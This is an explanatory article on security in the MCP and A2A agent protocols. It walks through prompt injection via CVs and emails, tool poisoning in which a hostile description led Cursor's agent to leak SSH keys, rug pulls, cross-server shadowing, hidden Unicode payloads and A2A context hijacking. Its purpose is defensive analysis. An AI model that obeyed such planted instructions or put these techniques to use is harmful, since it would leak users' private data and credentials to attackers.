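# Trust assumptions in agent communication protocols and compromise without code defects

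## How agents talk to tools and to each other

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, a system trained to continue text, to choose actions. It might search a mailbox or query a database, then use the results to choose its next step. The model only produces text, so other software has to carry out each action, and that software often comes from a different company than the agent. Two open protocols have become common. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent hand work to another.

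A protocol fixes the form and order of messages, so that two programs can work together even if their developers have never met. It does much less to establish whether either program should trust what the other sends. The security question is whether a hostile tool provider, or a hostile agent at the other end of a delegation, can take control of the agents that connect to it by sending only messages that the protocol permits, even when every program works as its developers intended. The answer depends on what the parties send each other and where it ends up.

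### Governance and use

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024 and contributed it to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. The other founding contributors were OpenAI and the payments company Block (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Google announced A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. IBM merged its own competing protocol into A2A that August, and the first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026. On 17 August 2026, A2A joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). By then the foundation had grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026).

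The foundation hosts the specifications but does not handle the traffic. A2A has no central operator (Rijo, *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, 2026), and any developer can set up an MCP server. Changes to MCP go through numbered public proposals. Under rules published with the July 2026 release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a proposal that changes the standard cannot become final until the project's conformance suite contains a matching test. These tests check whether software follows the standard, but they cannot show whether the person running it is honest.

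MCP is growing, but how much people use it is harder to establish. On 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits (SDKs), the libraries with which developers build MCP programs. On the same day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gave a figure of over 400 million, a fourfold rise within the year. Downloads overstate use because automated build systems fetch the same library repeatedly. In a single anecdote from a forum, relayed by the software news site InfoQ (2026), a consultancy said that one client's server had received only 61 calls over three months, all but three of them from the client's own engineers.

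Counts of actual calls are better evidence, and they are also rising. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times their January level, but it doesn't give the absolute number. The email service Resend passed a million MCP calls in a month. Claude's directory alone lists over 950 MCP servers, and Anthropic says millions of people use them every day.

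The public figures for A2A mostly count its backers. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported more than 150 supporting organisations in April 2026, and the project page, Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent2Agent (A2A)*, lists 262 organisations and 1,289 people who have contributed to it. A2A has also been deployed. Google, Microsoft and Amazon support A2A agents on their cloud platforms, and Huawei uses A2A to connect its phone assistant to the agents inside apps. None of these figures counts messages, so they cannot be used to compare A2A's traffic with MCP's.

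### One request through MCP

MCP connects a host to one or more tool servers. The host is an application, such as Claude Desktop or a code editor, that runs the language model and connects it to tools. A tool server is a program that offers tools, data or prompt templates to the host. For each tool server, the host creates a client, a component that manages the connection to that server. The server may run on the user's machine or remotely.

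Suppose a user asks the host whether to take an umbrella to New York. The host needs to know what tools it has, so its client sends each server a request named `tools/list`. A weather server's answer could look like this, shortened and adapted from the example on the Model Context Protocol page about tools:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [
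      {
        "name": "get_weather",
        "description": "Reports the weather right now in a given place",
        "inputSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "location": {
              "type": "string",
              "description": "Town or postcode"
            }
          },
          "required": ["location"]
        }
      }
    ],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
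    "cacheScope": "public"
  }
}
```

The format is JSON, a plain-text way of writing named fields. The `description` is prose for the model, and the `inputSchema` sets out what a call must contain. Together they make up the tool description. The `ttlMs` line lets the client reuse the list for 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes. Software can mechanically check that a location is a string of characters, but not that the prose in `description` is true, and the message contains nothing that would help it do so.

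The host then combines the tools of all its connected servers into a single registry for the model (Model Context Protocol, 2026, architecture overview). In the simplest arrangement, it copies every tool description into the model's context window, the text the model can use when it produces its next words. The model has only this text and what it learned in training, so at each step the host gives it the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the conversation so far and the new question. Hosts with many servers can load the descriptions gradually instead.

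Given the umbrella question, the model generates a short structured text that names `get_weather` and gives "New York" as the location. Nothing has happened outside the model yet. The host intercepts the proposed call, may ask the user to approve it, and sends it to the right server as a `tools/call` request. The MCP documentation describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and invoke them without the user naming one.

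The weather server runs its code and returns a result, such as a line of text giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies. The host usually adds that text to the same context window and runs the model again, and the model either answers the user or proposes another call. Hugging Face's *MCP Course documentation* notes that the host can also show the result directly to the user. If a call fails, for example because a date is in the past, the specification recommends that the client pass the server's error text to the model so that the model can correct itself and try again.

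A server can also change its list of tools during a conversation. A client can subscribe to notices of these changes, and when one arrives, the host typically fetches the new list and updates the tools available to the model.

According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) architecture page, the host keeps the full conversation history, each server is isolated from the others, and the host controls any interaction between them. However, one model reads the descriptions and results from every server in the same context window. The architecture overview limits MCP to the exchange of context and leaves the application to manage that context.

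The revision of 28 July 2026 changed how these messages travel. Before it, a client had to open with a handshake, a request named `initialize`. A remote server could then issue a session identifier that every later request had to carry, which tied the client to one machine or forced the operator to share session records among several. The revision removed both the handshake and the session. Every request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and normally the client's name, so any copy of the server can handle it. A client that wants to know in advance what a server supports may send an optional `server/discover` request. The names that clients and servers give in these fields serve debugging and compatibility, and neither side proves them. (The revision tightened the login rules separately.)

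As a side effect, a server that has to keep state between calls, such as a shopping basket, now returns an identifier in a tool result and relies on the model to repeat it in later calls. State that used to be kept in the transport layer therefore passes through the model's context window. Experiments from before July 2026 used the older exchange, but server text already reached the model by the same path, so findings about that path should mostly still apply.

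### One delegated task through A2A

A tool server offers functions for a model to call. A peer agent, as A2A uses the term, accepts a whole task and decides how to do it, often with its own model and tools. The caller sees none of this. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls this principle "Opaque Execution": agents work together using declared capabilities and exchanged information, without sharing their plans or how their tools work.

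*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, uses the example of a planning agent that needs a driving route and delegates the job to a vendor's agent it has never used before. In the first step, discovery, the planner fetches the vendor's Agent Card, a JSON document that lists the agent's identity, skills, address and login requirements. The card is normally at a fixed path on the vendor's web domain, though the planner's developer can also take it from a registry or enter it by hand. The vendor writes the whole card, including a description and sample requests for each skill, which other agents read when choosing where to send work. Ghumare remarks that the samples are closer to product copy than to documentation. Since version 1.0, the vendor can also sign the card cryptographically.

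The planner then authenticates itself using one of the methods listed on the card, which range from a simple API key to OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for granting one program limited access to another. Authentication identifies the planner to the vendor's agent, but it doesn't establish whether the vendor's agent will do honest or competent work.

The planner starts the job by calling the `SendMessage` operation with its request, for instance for a route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport that avoids tolls. The vendor's agent can reply immediately with a message, which ends the exchange. For longer work, it creates a task with its own identifier, and the task then moves through a set of defined states.

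While the task is in the "working" state, the planner can ask for its status at intervals or hold a connection open and receive updates. It can also register a web address to which the vendor's agent posts them. An update of this last kind can be very short:

```json
{
  "statusUpdate": {
    "taskId": "task-7c2",
    "contextId": "ctx-19",
    "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED" }
  }
}
```

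A task pauses in two states until the planner supplies what the vendor's agent needs. In "input required" the agent needs more information, and in "authorization required" it needs further credentials. This reverses the direction of the request, because the planner now has to decide whether to give the vendor's agent what it asks for.

A task ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected, and after that it accepts no further messages. The planner receives the task's output as artifacts, such as a document or a block of data. If the planner runs on a language model, its developer will usually put the artifacts into the model's context window, where they play the same role as an MCP tool result. The vendor's agent may have called its own MCP servers to produce the route. Ghumare expects this to be the normal arrangement, and the planner cannot see those calls through A2A.

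### Prompt injection

In both protocols, text from someone else's program ends up in a model's context window. This makes prompt injection possible, in which a model follows text in a piece of data as if it were an instruction from its user. For example, an agent summarising a mailbox might read an email that asks any AI system that reads it to send copies of the other messages to an outside address. If the model treats this request as part of its job, it proposes a call to the mail tool, and the host handles the proposal like any other. Both the mail tool and the host work as designed.

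The weakness comes from how language models take in text. A host can mark which parts of the context window come from the developer, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give those parts different weight. But the markings are part of the same input as the text they label, and the model has only learned a tendency to follow them. Databases had a similar problem when attackers typed commands into web forms. Engineers largely solved it by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. This is hard to do with a language model because it has to interpret the data. Sometimes the user also wants the model to follow instructions in the data, as when someone asks an agent to install a program according to the manual.

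Tool descriptions are meant to influence when and how a model uses a tool, so text that reads like an instruction is normal there and isn't by itself a sign of an attack. Whether a model follows a planted instruction varies between attempts, so experimenters report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack reached its goal.

### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

The Model Context Protocol specification uses capitalized keywords to show how binding each of its demands on hosts and servers is. Their meanings come from a convention of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind many internet standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement, and a program that ignores it does not conform. SHOULD marks a strong recommendation, which a developer may depart from for good reason after weighing the consequences, and the program still conforms. MAY and OPTIONAL leave the choice to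 the developer.

In MCP, a server that offers tools MUST list them on request, and the list MAY change over time. According to the tools page, there SHOULD always be a person who can refuse a tool call, so a host could still conform if its developers had a reason to let every call run without asking. Clients SHOULD also show the user what they are about to send to a server and validate results before passing them to the model. The previous revision of the specification made authorization OPTIONAL (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

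The MCP specification gives key words such as "must" their formal meaning only when they are in capitals. Its overview contains the sentence "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", with a lower-case "must", so the sentence states a principle rather than a testable requirement. The maintainers write that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and recommend that developers build consent into their applications.

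Some requirements marked MUST are also hard to rely on. Servers MUST sanitize their outputs, but clients have no general way to tell whether a server has done so. Clients MUST treat a tool's annotations (optional notes about its behavior) as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but the tools page gives no way to decide which servers to trust.

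## What counts as compromise without a code defect

An attacker compromises an agent by sending it something that makes it act, or give away data, against the wishes of its user and its operator. Security engineers usually trace such an event to an error in a program's code, and a patch that corrects the error stops the attack. The software around agents has many such errors. But an agent that uses MCP or A2A can also do harm while every program involved works as its developers intended, and then no patch to a single program removes the cause.

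Sorting these events by the change that would have prevented them separates four causes. An implementation defect is an error in one program's code, which a patch to that program removes. A deployment mistake is a bad choice by whoever set the system up, such as giving an agent a password that grants more access than the agent needs, and that person can correct it without changing any code. A specification gap is a security property that the protocol does not guarantee even when every party follows its rules, so the rules have to change. The fourth cause is in the language model, which can fail to distinguish its user's instructions from instructions in a document it is reading.

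This sorting does not depend on whether anyone meant harm. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, separates security incidents, in which somebody manipulates the system without authorization, from safety failures, in which the system follows valid instructions to a harmful result. It adds that the two often occur together, as when a planted document leads a model to delete a database as though the deletion were authorized. A model that misreads a harmless document can do the same damage, and limits on what the model may delete would help in both cases.

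### One file, four leaks

Suppose an outsider wants `salaries.xlsx`, a spreadsheet where a company keeps everyone's pay. The company runs a recruitment assistant on its website that answers job applicants' questions, and an HR agent that helps staff and has permission to read the spreadsheet and send email.

The recruitment assistant gets its documents from an MCP tool server meant to serve only a folder of job adverts. The server checks that each requested path begins with that folder's name, but its developer forgot that a path can also lead back up to the parent folder. The outsider gets the assistant to request a path that starts in the adverts folder and ends at `salaries.xlsx`, and the server returns the file. This is an implementation defect. It also breaks MCP's rules, because *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires servers to validate all tool inputs and implement proper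 access controls.

Now suppose that the server's code is correct, but the administrator who installed it made a deployment mistake by setting the permitted folder to the top level of the company's shared drive. When the outsider asks the assistant for the pay spreadsheet, the server returns it, as configured.

The specification gap involves the HR agent, which accepts tasks over A2A from the payroll department's software and from an outside recruitment contractor. A2A groups related tasks into a conversation with a context identifier, which a client can attach to a new task so that the agent takes the earlier exchanges into account. The payroll software has been discussing the spreadsheet in one of these conversations. The contractor's agent logs in with its own valid credentials, attaches that conversation's identifier, which it has seen in a shared log, and asks for a summary so far. The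 message passes the HR agent's checks, and the agent answers from the conversation's history. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the A2A specification, reports that the rules tie each task to the client that created it but do not do the same for contexts. Software that follows every rule can therefore give the contractor the figures.

In the last case, the outsider applies for a job. The CV contains a paragraph asking any AI system that reads it to attach the pay spreadsheet to the acknowledgment email. An HR employee tells the HR agent to read the new CVs and acknowledge them. The model proposes one call to read the spreadsheet and another to email it to the applicant. The agent has permission to do both, the calls have the right form, and the host carries them out.

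| Cause | What would have stopped the leak | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation defect | A patch that works out where a path really ends before comparing it with the permitted folder | The tool server's developer |
| Deployment mistake | A narrower folder setting | The company's administrator |
| Specification gap | A rule that an agent must refuse a conversation to any client without its owner's permission | A2A's maintainers, and then every developer who implements A2A |
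| Model's failure to tell instruction from data | A model that reliably ignores instructions in CVs or, failing that, an agent that cannot both reach the spreadsheet and send mail while it reads them | The model's developer or the company |

The boundaries are less clear than they appear in the table. The developer of the HR agent could have checked who owned the conversation, since A2A does not forbid it. The omission is still not an implementation defect, because a program without the check conforms to the protocol, and other developers following the same specification can leave it out too. The CV case is also partly a deployment mistake, since an agent that reads strangers' documents arguably should never have had access to both the pay data and outgoing mail.

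Actual attacks often need more than one cause. *Attacking the MCP Trust Boundary*, by Wallarm, a company that sells security for software interfaces, describes a 2025 demonstration by the research firm Invariant Labs. A user asked an agent to look at the open issues, or bug reports, of a public project on the code-hosting site GitHub. One issue contained planted instructions. The model followed them and published material from the user's private repositories in a proposed change to the public project. GitHub's MCP server was unmodified and worked as specified. Wallarm blames the architecture, but the user had also connected the server with an access token that covered both private and public repositories. A token limited to the public project would have kept the private code out of reach, even with the same model and planted text. The wider token was not clearly a mistake, though, because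 many people connect an agent to GitHub so that it can work across all their projects.

### A formal test for specification gaps

It is easy to blame a protocol for a failure that belongs to someone's code or settings. Lotfi and colleagues guard against this with a formal definition. They model A2A as a finite-state machine, which lists the states an exchange can be in and the steps that lead from one to another. A step is written

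τ = (s, σ, g, s′)

and it means that the exchange moves from state *s* to state *s′* when event *σ* occurs, provided that a condition *g*, called the guard, holds. A protocol-level vulnerability then has three parts:

V = (π, ρ, φ)

The first part, *π*, is an attack trace, a sequence of steps from the start of the attack to the harm. The trace must be feasible, which means that every step exists in the machine and a party that obeys all the rules can satisfy every guard. *ρ* is the security property that the trace violates, and it must be a goal that the specification itself states. *φ* is the missing primitive, meaning the field, check or rule whose absence makes the trace possible. Finally, the specification must contain no requirement, whether MUST, SHOULD or MAY, that already blocks the trace.

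In the contractor's case, the trace begins with a valid login. The contractor's agent then sends a message with the payroll conversation's context identifier but no task identifier, and the HR agent opens a new task in that conversation and replies. The guard on opening the task requires only that the two identifiers not contradict each other, so a message with no task identifier always passes. The violated property is the confidentiality of one client's data from another, and the missing primitive is a record of each conversation's owner and a check against that record.

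Here, "obeys" means what Lotfi and colleagues call full compliance. A fully compliant party satisfies every MUST and every SHOULD and turns on every safeguard that the specification leaves optional, such as signing Agent Cards. An ordinary conforming program can do much less. The stricter condition excludes attacks that succeed only because someone left a protection off. Without it, an analyst could turn off card signing, forge a card and report a flaw in the protocol. The attacker must also be compliant, so it logs in with real credentials and sends only messages that the protocol allows.

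Eleven vulnerabilities in A2A passed this test, but the test has limits. It depends on showing that something is absent from a long document. Reviewers rejected four of the sixteen candidates that the automated checks had accepted, because existing rules already prevented them. A specification that promises less security can also have fewer vulnerabilities under this definition, and one that stated no security goals would have none, however dangerous it was to use. The test also doesn't measure how a protocol fares in practice, where many operators leave the optional protections off.

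Applying the test to MCP raises a further difficulty. A server that plants an instruction in a tool result has arguably broken the rule that servers MUST sanitize their outputs, so the attack needs a non-compliant party and does not count as a specification gap. By assuming full compliance, the test excludes the dishonesty that the client has to worry about. The tools page has no rule that a tool description must be true or free of instructions, so a hostile description could pass the test where a hostile result might not, even though both reach the model in the same context window.

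### Three meanings of "loosely specified"

People who call an agent protocol loosely specified may mean that its specification leaves something out, makes a safeguard optional, or lets a party vouch for itself. Each problem needs a different fix.

A protocol is silent when it contains no rule and no mechanism for a property that matters. Examples include the ownership of A2A conversations and the identity of the original user when a task passes through several agents, since each agent learns only who called it directly. Operators cannot switch on a missing protection, so the maintainers have to add it. The maintainers may reply that they left the matter to developers on purpose. Lotfi and colleagues accept a deliberate exclusion as an answer, but not a vague handover to developers. That is probably the most contestable choice in their method, because a general-purpose protocol has to leave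 much to the systems built on it.

Some protocols define safeguards but let parties omit them. In A2A, signatures on Agent Cards are optional. In MCP, two servers can each offer a tool called `search`, and a host that merges their lists could send a query to the wrong one. Clients SHOULD keep the tools apart, for example by prefixing each name with an identifier for the server. The name a server gives itself is not a reliable identifier, because another server may use the same one.

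Maintainers can fix this kind of looseness by making a recommended safeguard mandatory, as MCP's maintainers have done at least once. A server sometimes needs to ask the user for something in the middle of a job, such as confirmation before it deletes files. Earlier revisions of the protocol recommended that servers do this only while handling a request from the client. The protocol has required this since July 2026, so that each prompt traces back to something the user or the agent started (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

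Self-asserted claims are harder to repair. The protocol provides a field, the sender fills it in, and nobody else confirms it. MCP's tool annotations include four yes-or-no hints of this kind, which indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. If a server leaves them out, clients should assume that the tool can make destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat, and reaches outside. But a hostile server can label a tool that deletes files as read-only, and a host might then run it without asking the user.

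In a post on the history of MCP's tool annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026) recounts that Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the review how a client could use a flag it knew it could not trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The designers settled on calling every annotation a hint and leaving each client to decide how much weight to give it. The post distinguishes a hint, which informs a decision, from a contract, which somebody enforces. A safeguard that works only when the claim it relies on is true needs a contract, which the post places in the authorization layer, the transport or the software that runs the tool.

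A valid signature on an A2A card proves who published the card, but not that its claims are true. A vendor that cannot review tax returns can still sign a card that advertises tax review. Full compliance with the protocol doesn't help the client, because the vendor's claim remains unverified. The client would need evidence from someone other than the vendor, such as an attestation (a third party's signed statement that the claim is true).

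### Does MCP have binding security rules?

Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, claims that the MCP specification "does not define normative security requirements", meaning requirements that a program must meet to conform. Syed's document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and is intended as information for developers and operators, not as a standard.

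When a user logs in to a protected service, an authorization server issues the client an access token, a string that the client then presents with every request. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to state which tool server it wants the token for, and requires that server to check that the token was issued for it. Without this check, a dishonest weather server could use a token it received from a user to access that user's calendar server. *Authorization* also forbids a tool server from passing the client's token to another service.

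Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) contains more such rules. Clients MUST use PKCE, which ties a login to the program that started it, so that a thief who intercepts the login code cannot exchange it for a token. If the authorization server does not advertise support for PKCE, the client MUST refuse to continue. These rules are exact enough for a tester to check whether a program follows them.

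The check on a token's intended server was already required when Syed wrote in June 2026, shortly before the July revision, so the timing does not justify the charge either. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) does not list the check among the revision's changes. The revision did add other rules. Clients now MUST NOT reuse credentials from one authorization server with another, and if a login response names the authorization server that issued it, they MUST compare that name with the one they expected. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, describes the revision as turning lessons from earlier failures into fixed requirements.

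A narrower version of the charge holds up better. These rules all govern authorization, which is OPTIONAL in MCP. Remote servers that support it SHOULD follow the specification's method. Servers that run on the user's machine and communicate through STDIO (a program's standard input and output) SHOULD NOT follow it, and instead take their credentials from the environment. The rules also cover who may call a server but have almost no bearing on how the server's text affects the model, so a server that handles every access token correctly can still be hostile.

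A protocol can enforce a rule only where the party at the other end can see a violation and refuse to continue. This helps explain why MCP, as its maintainers admit, cannot enforce its own security principles. In the November 2025 revision of Model Context Protocol's *Specification*, those principles are mostly about users' consent and their control over their data. By contrast, all messages MUST follow the standard JSON-RPC 2.0 format (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and a receiver can reject one that does not. A server that receives a token meant for another server answers with an error. Remote requests now carry the operation's name in both a header and the body, and servers reject requests where the two disagree.

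A `tools/call` request does not show the server whether the user consented. The message is the same whether the user read and approved the call, clicked through the dialog without looking, or never saw a dialog. Wallarm writes that a client that approves every call automatically "breaks nothing in the handshake". If the maintainers made the consent principles binding by writing them in capitals, a test laboratory could examine a host and find that it never requests consent, but the server would still receive the same message.

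### What validation can check

Several of the binding rules tell developers to validate something, but developers can easily expect too much from validation. It compares a message with a prewritten description of acceptable messages. In MCP that description is usually a JSON Schema, like the `inputSchema` of a tool. Software can use it to check form, such as whether the required fields are present, and type, such as whether a temperature is a number. If a tool needs no parameters, its developer can declare that it accepts only an empty object, and the server can then reject any call with an extra field. Developers can also add range checks, so that a booking tool rejects a departure date in the past.

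Ordinary code can also check destinations, though this takes some care. Some tools fetch whatever web address the model gives them, and an attacker may try to steer such a tool toward a machine inside the company's network. Syed recommends that the server look up the IP address for a domain name and compare it with a list of forbidden ranges at the moment it connects. An earlier check is not enough, because the attacker can change where the name points before the server connects. If the site redirects the request, the server has to repeat the check.

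Whether a model should obey a piece of text is a different sort of question. One of the example tools in the MCP documentation returns a temperature and a humidity, which must be numbers, and a description of the weather, which must be a string. "Partly cloudy" passes the check. So would a paragraph telling the model to open the user's mailbox, because that is a string too. The developer could tighten the schema:

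```json
"conditions": {
  "type": "string",
  "enum": ["clear", "cloudy", "rain", "snow"]
}
```

The `enum` line restricts the answer to one of four words, which leaves no room for an instruction. This kind of restriction helps with any tool whose possible answers a developer can list beforehand. It does not make the answers true, since the server can still report rain on a clear day. It also does not help with tools meant to return free text, which include most of the tools that make an agent useful, such as those that read emails, web pages, documents and source code.

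A more sophisticated validator would have the same problem. An agent should act on the sentence "Send the report to the accountant" if the user types it, but not if it appears in a stranger's CV. If it appears in an office procedure that the user has asked the agent to carry out, the agent should probably act on it. The right response depends on who wrote the sentence and how much authority the user has given that person, and the sentence itself contains neither fact.

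Filters that search for suspicious wording try to guess from the text whether a message is an attack. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C advises caution with filters that block known attack phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. A filter may still catch careless attackers, but getting through it shows only that a message doesn't match the patterns its developers thought of.

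### SQL injection and prepared statements

The way engineers stopped attackers from typing commands into web forms shows in detail what a language model lacks. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a staff directory has a search box, and the program behind it builds its query by pasting the typed name into a line of SQL:

```sql
SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE name = '[text from the search box]'
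```

The database receives a single string, and its parser uses quotation marks to separate the command from the name. If someone types a quotation mark into the search box, the parser ends the name early and treats the rest of the typed text as part of the command. An attacker can use this to read or change other parts of the database.

A prepared statement avoids the problem by sending the command with a gap in it:

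```sql
SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE name = ?
```

The database parses this line first, which fixes what the query will do. The program then sends the name separately, and the database uses it as the value for the gap. Because parsing is already finished, a quotation mark is treated as part of the name, which probably matches nobody. This protection works for every possible input without anyone having to recognise an attack. Developers took years to adopt it widely. According to David C, attacks of this kind peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites.

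The closest a language model comes to separating instructions from data is its training to give the user's messages priority over text that the host has labelled as data. David C lists this training among current lines of research, along with attempts to detect injected text and ways of marking data so that a model treats it as data. In David C's view, all of these impose a distinction that the technology lacks, because a model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text before it.

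A database can keep a name away from its parser because it only has to compare the name with other strings, whereas a model has to interpret a CV to summarise it. Training can lower the attacker's success rate, but it doesn't give the guarantee that a prepared statement does, because the attacker can try again with different wording.

David C argues that developers can reduce this risk but not remove it, and that a language model may be the wrong choice where the remaining risk is unacceptable. This is an experienced engineer's judgement about how present models work, and it does not rule out a future model that keeps the two kinds of text apart internally.

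A closer counterpart to the prepared statement is ordinary code outside the model that decides which tools the agent may use before the model reads any untrusted text. The developer can then settle in advance what the input can affect. If the HR agent had no access to the spreadsheet while it handled applications, nothing in the CV could have changed that. The comparison is imperfect because the CV could still influence anything that remained permitted, including the wording of the email and the agent's assessment of the candidate.

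### The confused deputy

The CV attack also belongs to an older family of problems, in which a program uses its special permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Norm Hardy named the problem in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* and illustrated it with a story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers there could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory, where it recorded statistics, but the company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the compiler overwrote the bills.

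The compiler is the deputy in the title. It had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, but no way to specify which authority applied when it opened a file. Its developers could have added a check for the billing file, but any other program with permissions of its own would have needed a similar check. Hardy preferred that customers pass the compiler not a file name but a *capability*, a reference to a file that also carries permission to use it. A customer who may not write to the billing file has no such capability to pass.

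Model Context Protocol (2025) uses the term for a narrower problem with logins through proxy servers, which are tool servers that stand between MCP clients and a third-party service. A proxy may use one fixed identity with the third party for all its clients. Once a user approves that identity, their browser keeps a cookie recording the consent. An attacker can then register a new client with the proxy and send the user a link that starts a login. The third party recognises the identity and the cookie, skips its consent screen and issues a login code, which ends up with the attacker's client. The proxy is the deputy here, and the documentation requires it to get the user's consent separately for each newly registered client before it forwards the login.

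A language model is harder to repair. David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", and the HR agent fits the description because it reads an applicant's words while holding an employee's authority. The article cites a rule of thumb from an online discussion between the developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. Under this rule, the HR agent could do no more while reading the CV than the applicant could do alone. Hardy's capabilities in effect do the same for the compiler, since the customer's request arrives with only the customer's permissions.

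It is hard to determine whose request the agent is carrying out. In Hardy's compiler, one line of code opened the statistics file and another opened the file the customer named, so a programmer could attach the right permission to each. A model generates all its tool calls by the same process, from one context window that may hold text from the employee, the applicant and several tool servers. Each call names a tool and its arguments but not the text that prompted it. The host receives a request to read `salaries.xlsx` from an agent that has permission to read it.

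A host can get around this only crudely, by treating the whole session as tainted from the moment the model reads something untrusted, then refusing any sensitive call or asking for fresh approval. Model Context Protocol discusses this approach in connection with future annotations. It would have stopped the CV from causing the agent to send out the spreadsheet. It would also block or delay an employee who reads a promising application and asks the agent, in the same conversation, what the company pays for similar work.

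## When a tool server is compromised

A tool server can be hostile from the start, or an attacker can take over an honest one. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes the usual method, in which an attacker gets a hostile server listed in a public registry where users find servers to add to their hosts. Once a user has connected it, the attacker controls only what that server sends, not the host, the model or the other servers. Any further harm depends on how the model responds to the server's text.

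### Instructions in a tool description

A host that copies a tool description into the model's context assumes that the description is an honest account of the tool. Tool poisoning exploits this assumption by putting instructions to the model in the description. The name comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025), in which Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer demonstrated the attack on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

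Their server offered a tool that added two numbers and took an extra text parameter called `sidenote`. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to first read two files and copy their contents into `sidenote`, while chatting about arithmetic and not mentioning the files. One file was Cursor's MCP settings, which often hold credentials for other servers, and the other was the user's private SSH key, which can give access to other machines. When the user asked for a sum, the agent followed all of these instructions.

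Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog showed a short tool name, and even the expanded view left out the part of the argument that contained the key. The exchange also followed the format. A description may be any string, the server had declared `sidenote` as text, and the call matched the schema.

This demonstration showed that the attack could work, but it included screenshots from only one host, Cursor, and no count of attempts. Invariant Labs wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Zapier were also susceptible but showed no results for them. The company also had a commercial interest in the problem. Ten days later, its *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced a scanner for these attacks.

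A more careful approval dialog would have helped, though perhaps not always. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, points out that a host draws the dialog and fills the model's context separately, and that MCP does not require the two to match. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, includes a block of tag characters that common programs do not display. An attacker can use them to write an instruction that the model receives but the user cannot see. All eight of Rashidi's attack techniques got their text into the model's context, but only this one was invisible to a reviewer who saw the whole description.

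Rashidi tested only whether the text arrived, not whether a model would obey it. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tried a similar attack on 18 models, using zero-width characters and characters that change the direction of writing. It failed in all 209 valid tests. Plain sentences worked much better, so the more practical danger is probably an instruction written in plain language in a description that nobody checks.

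### A description changed after approval

A user who approves a tool assumes it will stay the same. But MCP lets a server change its tool list at any time, so the server can show a harmless description until the user approves it and then replace it with a harmful one. Invariant Labs called this a rug pull. The user may never see a second approval dialog.

A server can notify the host that its tool list has changed, but the notice only prompts the host to fetch the new list, and none of Rashidi's techniques forced a new approval. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) adds that MCP does not tie a description to a version number or a cryptographic fingerprint. An audit therefore covers only the text the auditor read, and the server can send different text the next day.

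Shaikh and Montaruli reported the problem to the maintainers of the MCP SDK, who rejected the report, answering that the protection is the host's review of tool calls, "not a notification the attacker controls." They are right that a hostile server would not send the notification. But reviewing tool calls only works if the reviewer can see what is in them, and Cursor hid the relevant part in Invariant Labs' demonstration.

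### Interference with another server's tools

The model reads every server's tool descriptions together, so it can apply a rule from one server to another server's tool, even though users might reasonably expect a tool's description to affect only that tool.

In their second demonstration, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send email and a hostile server with another number-adding tool. The hostile tool's description contained a false claim that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a particular address, which would forward it to the real recipient. When the user asked the agent to email someone, it sent the message to the attacker. Invariant Labs called this shadowing.

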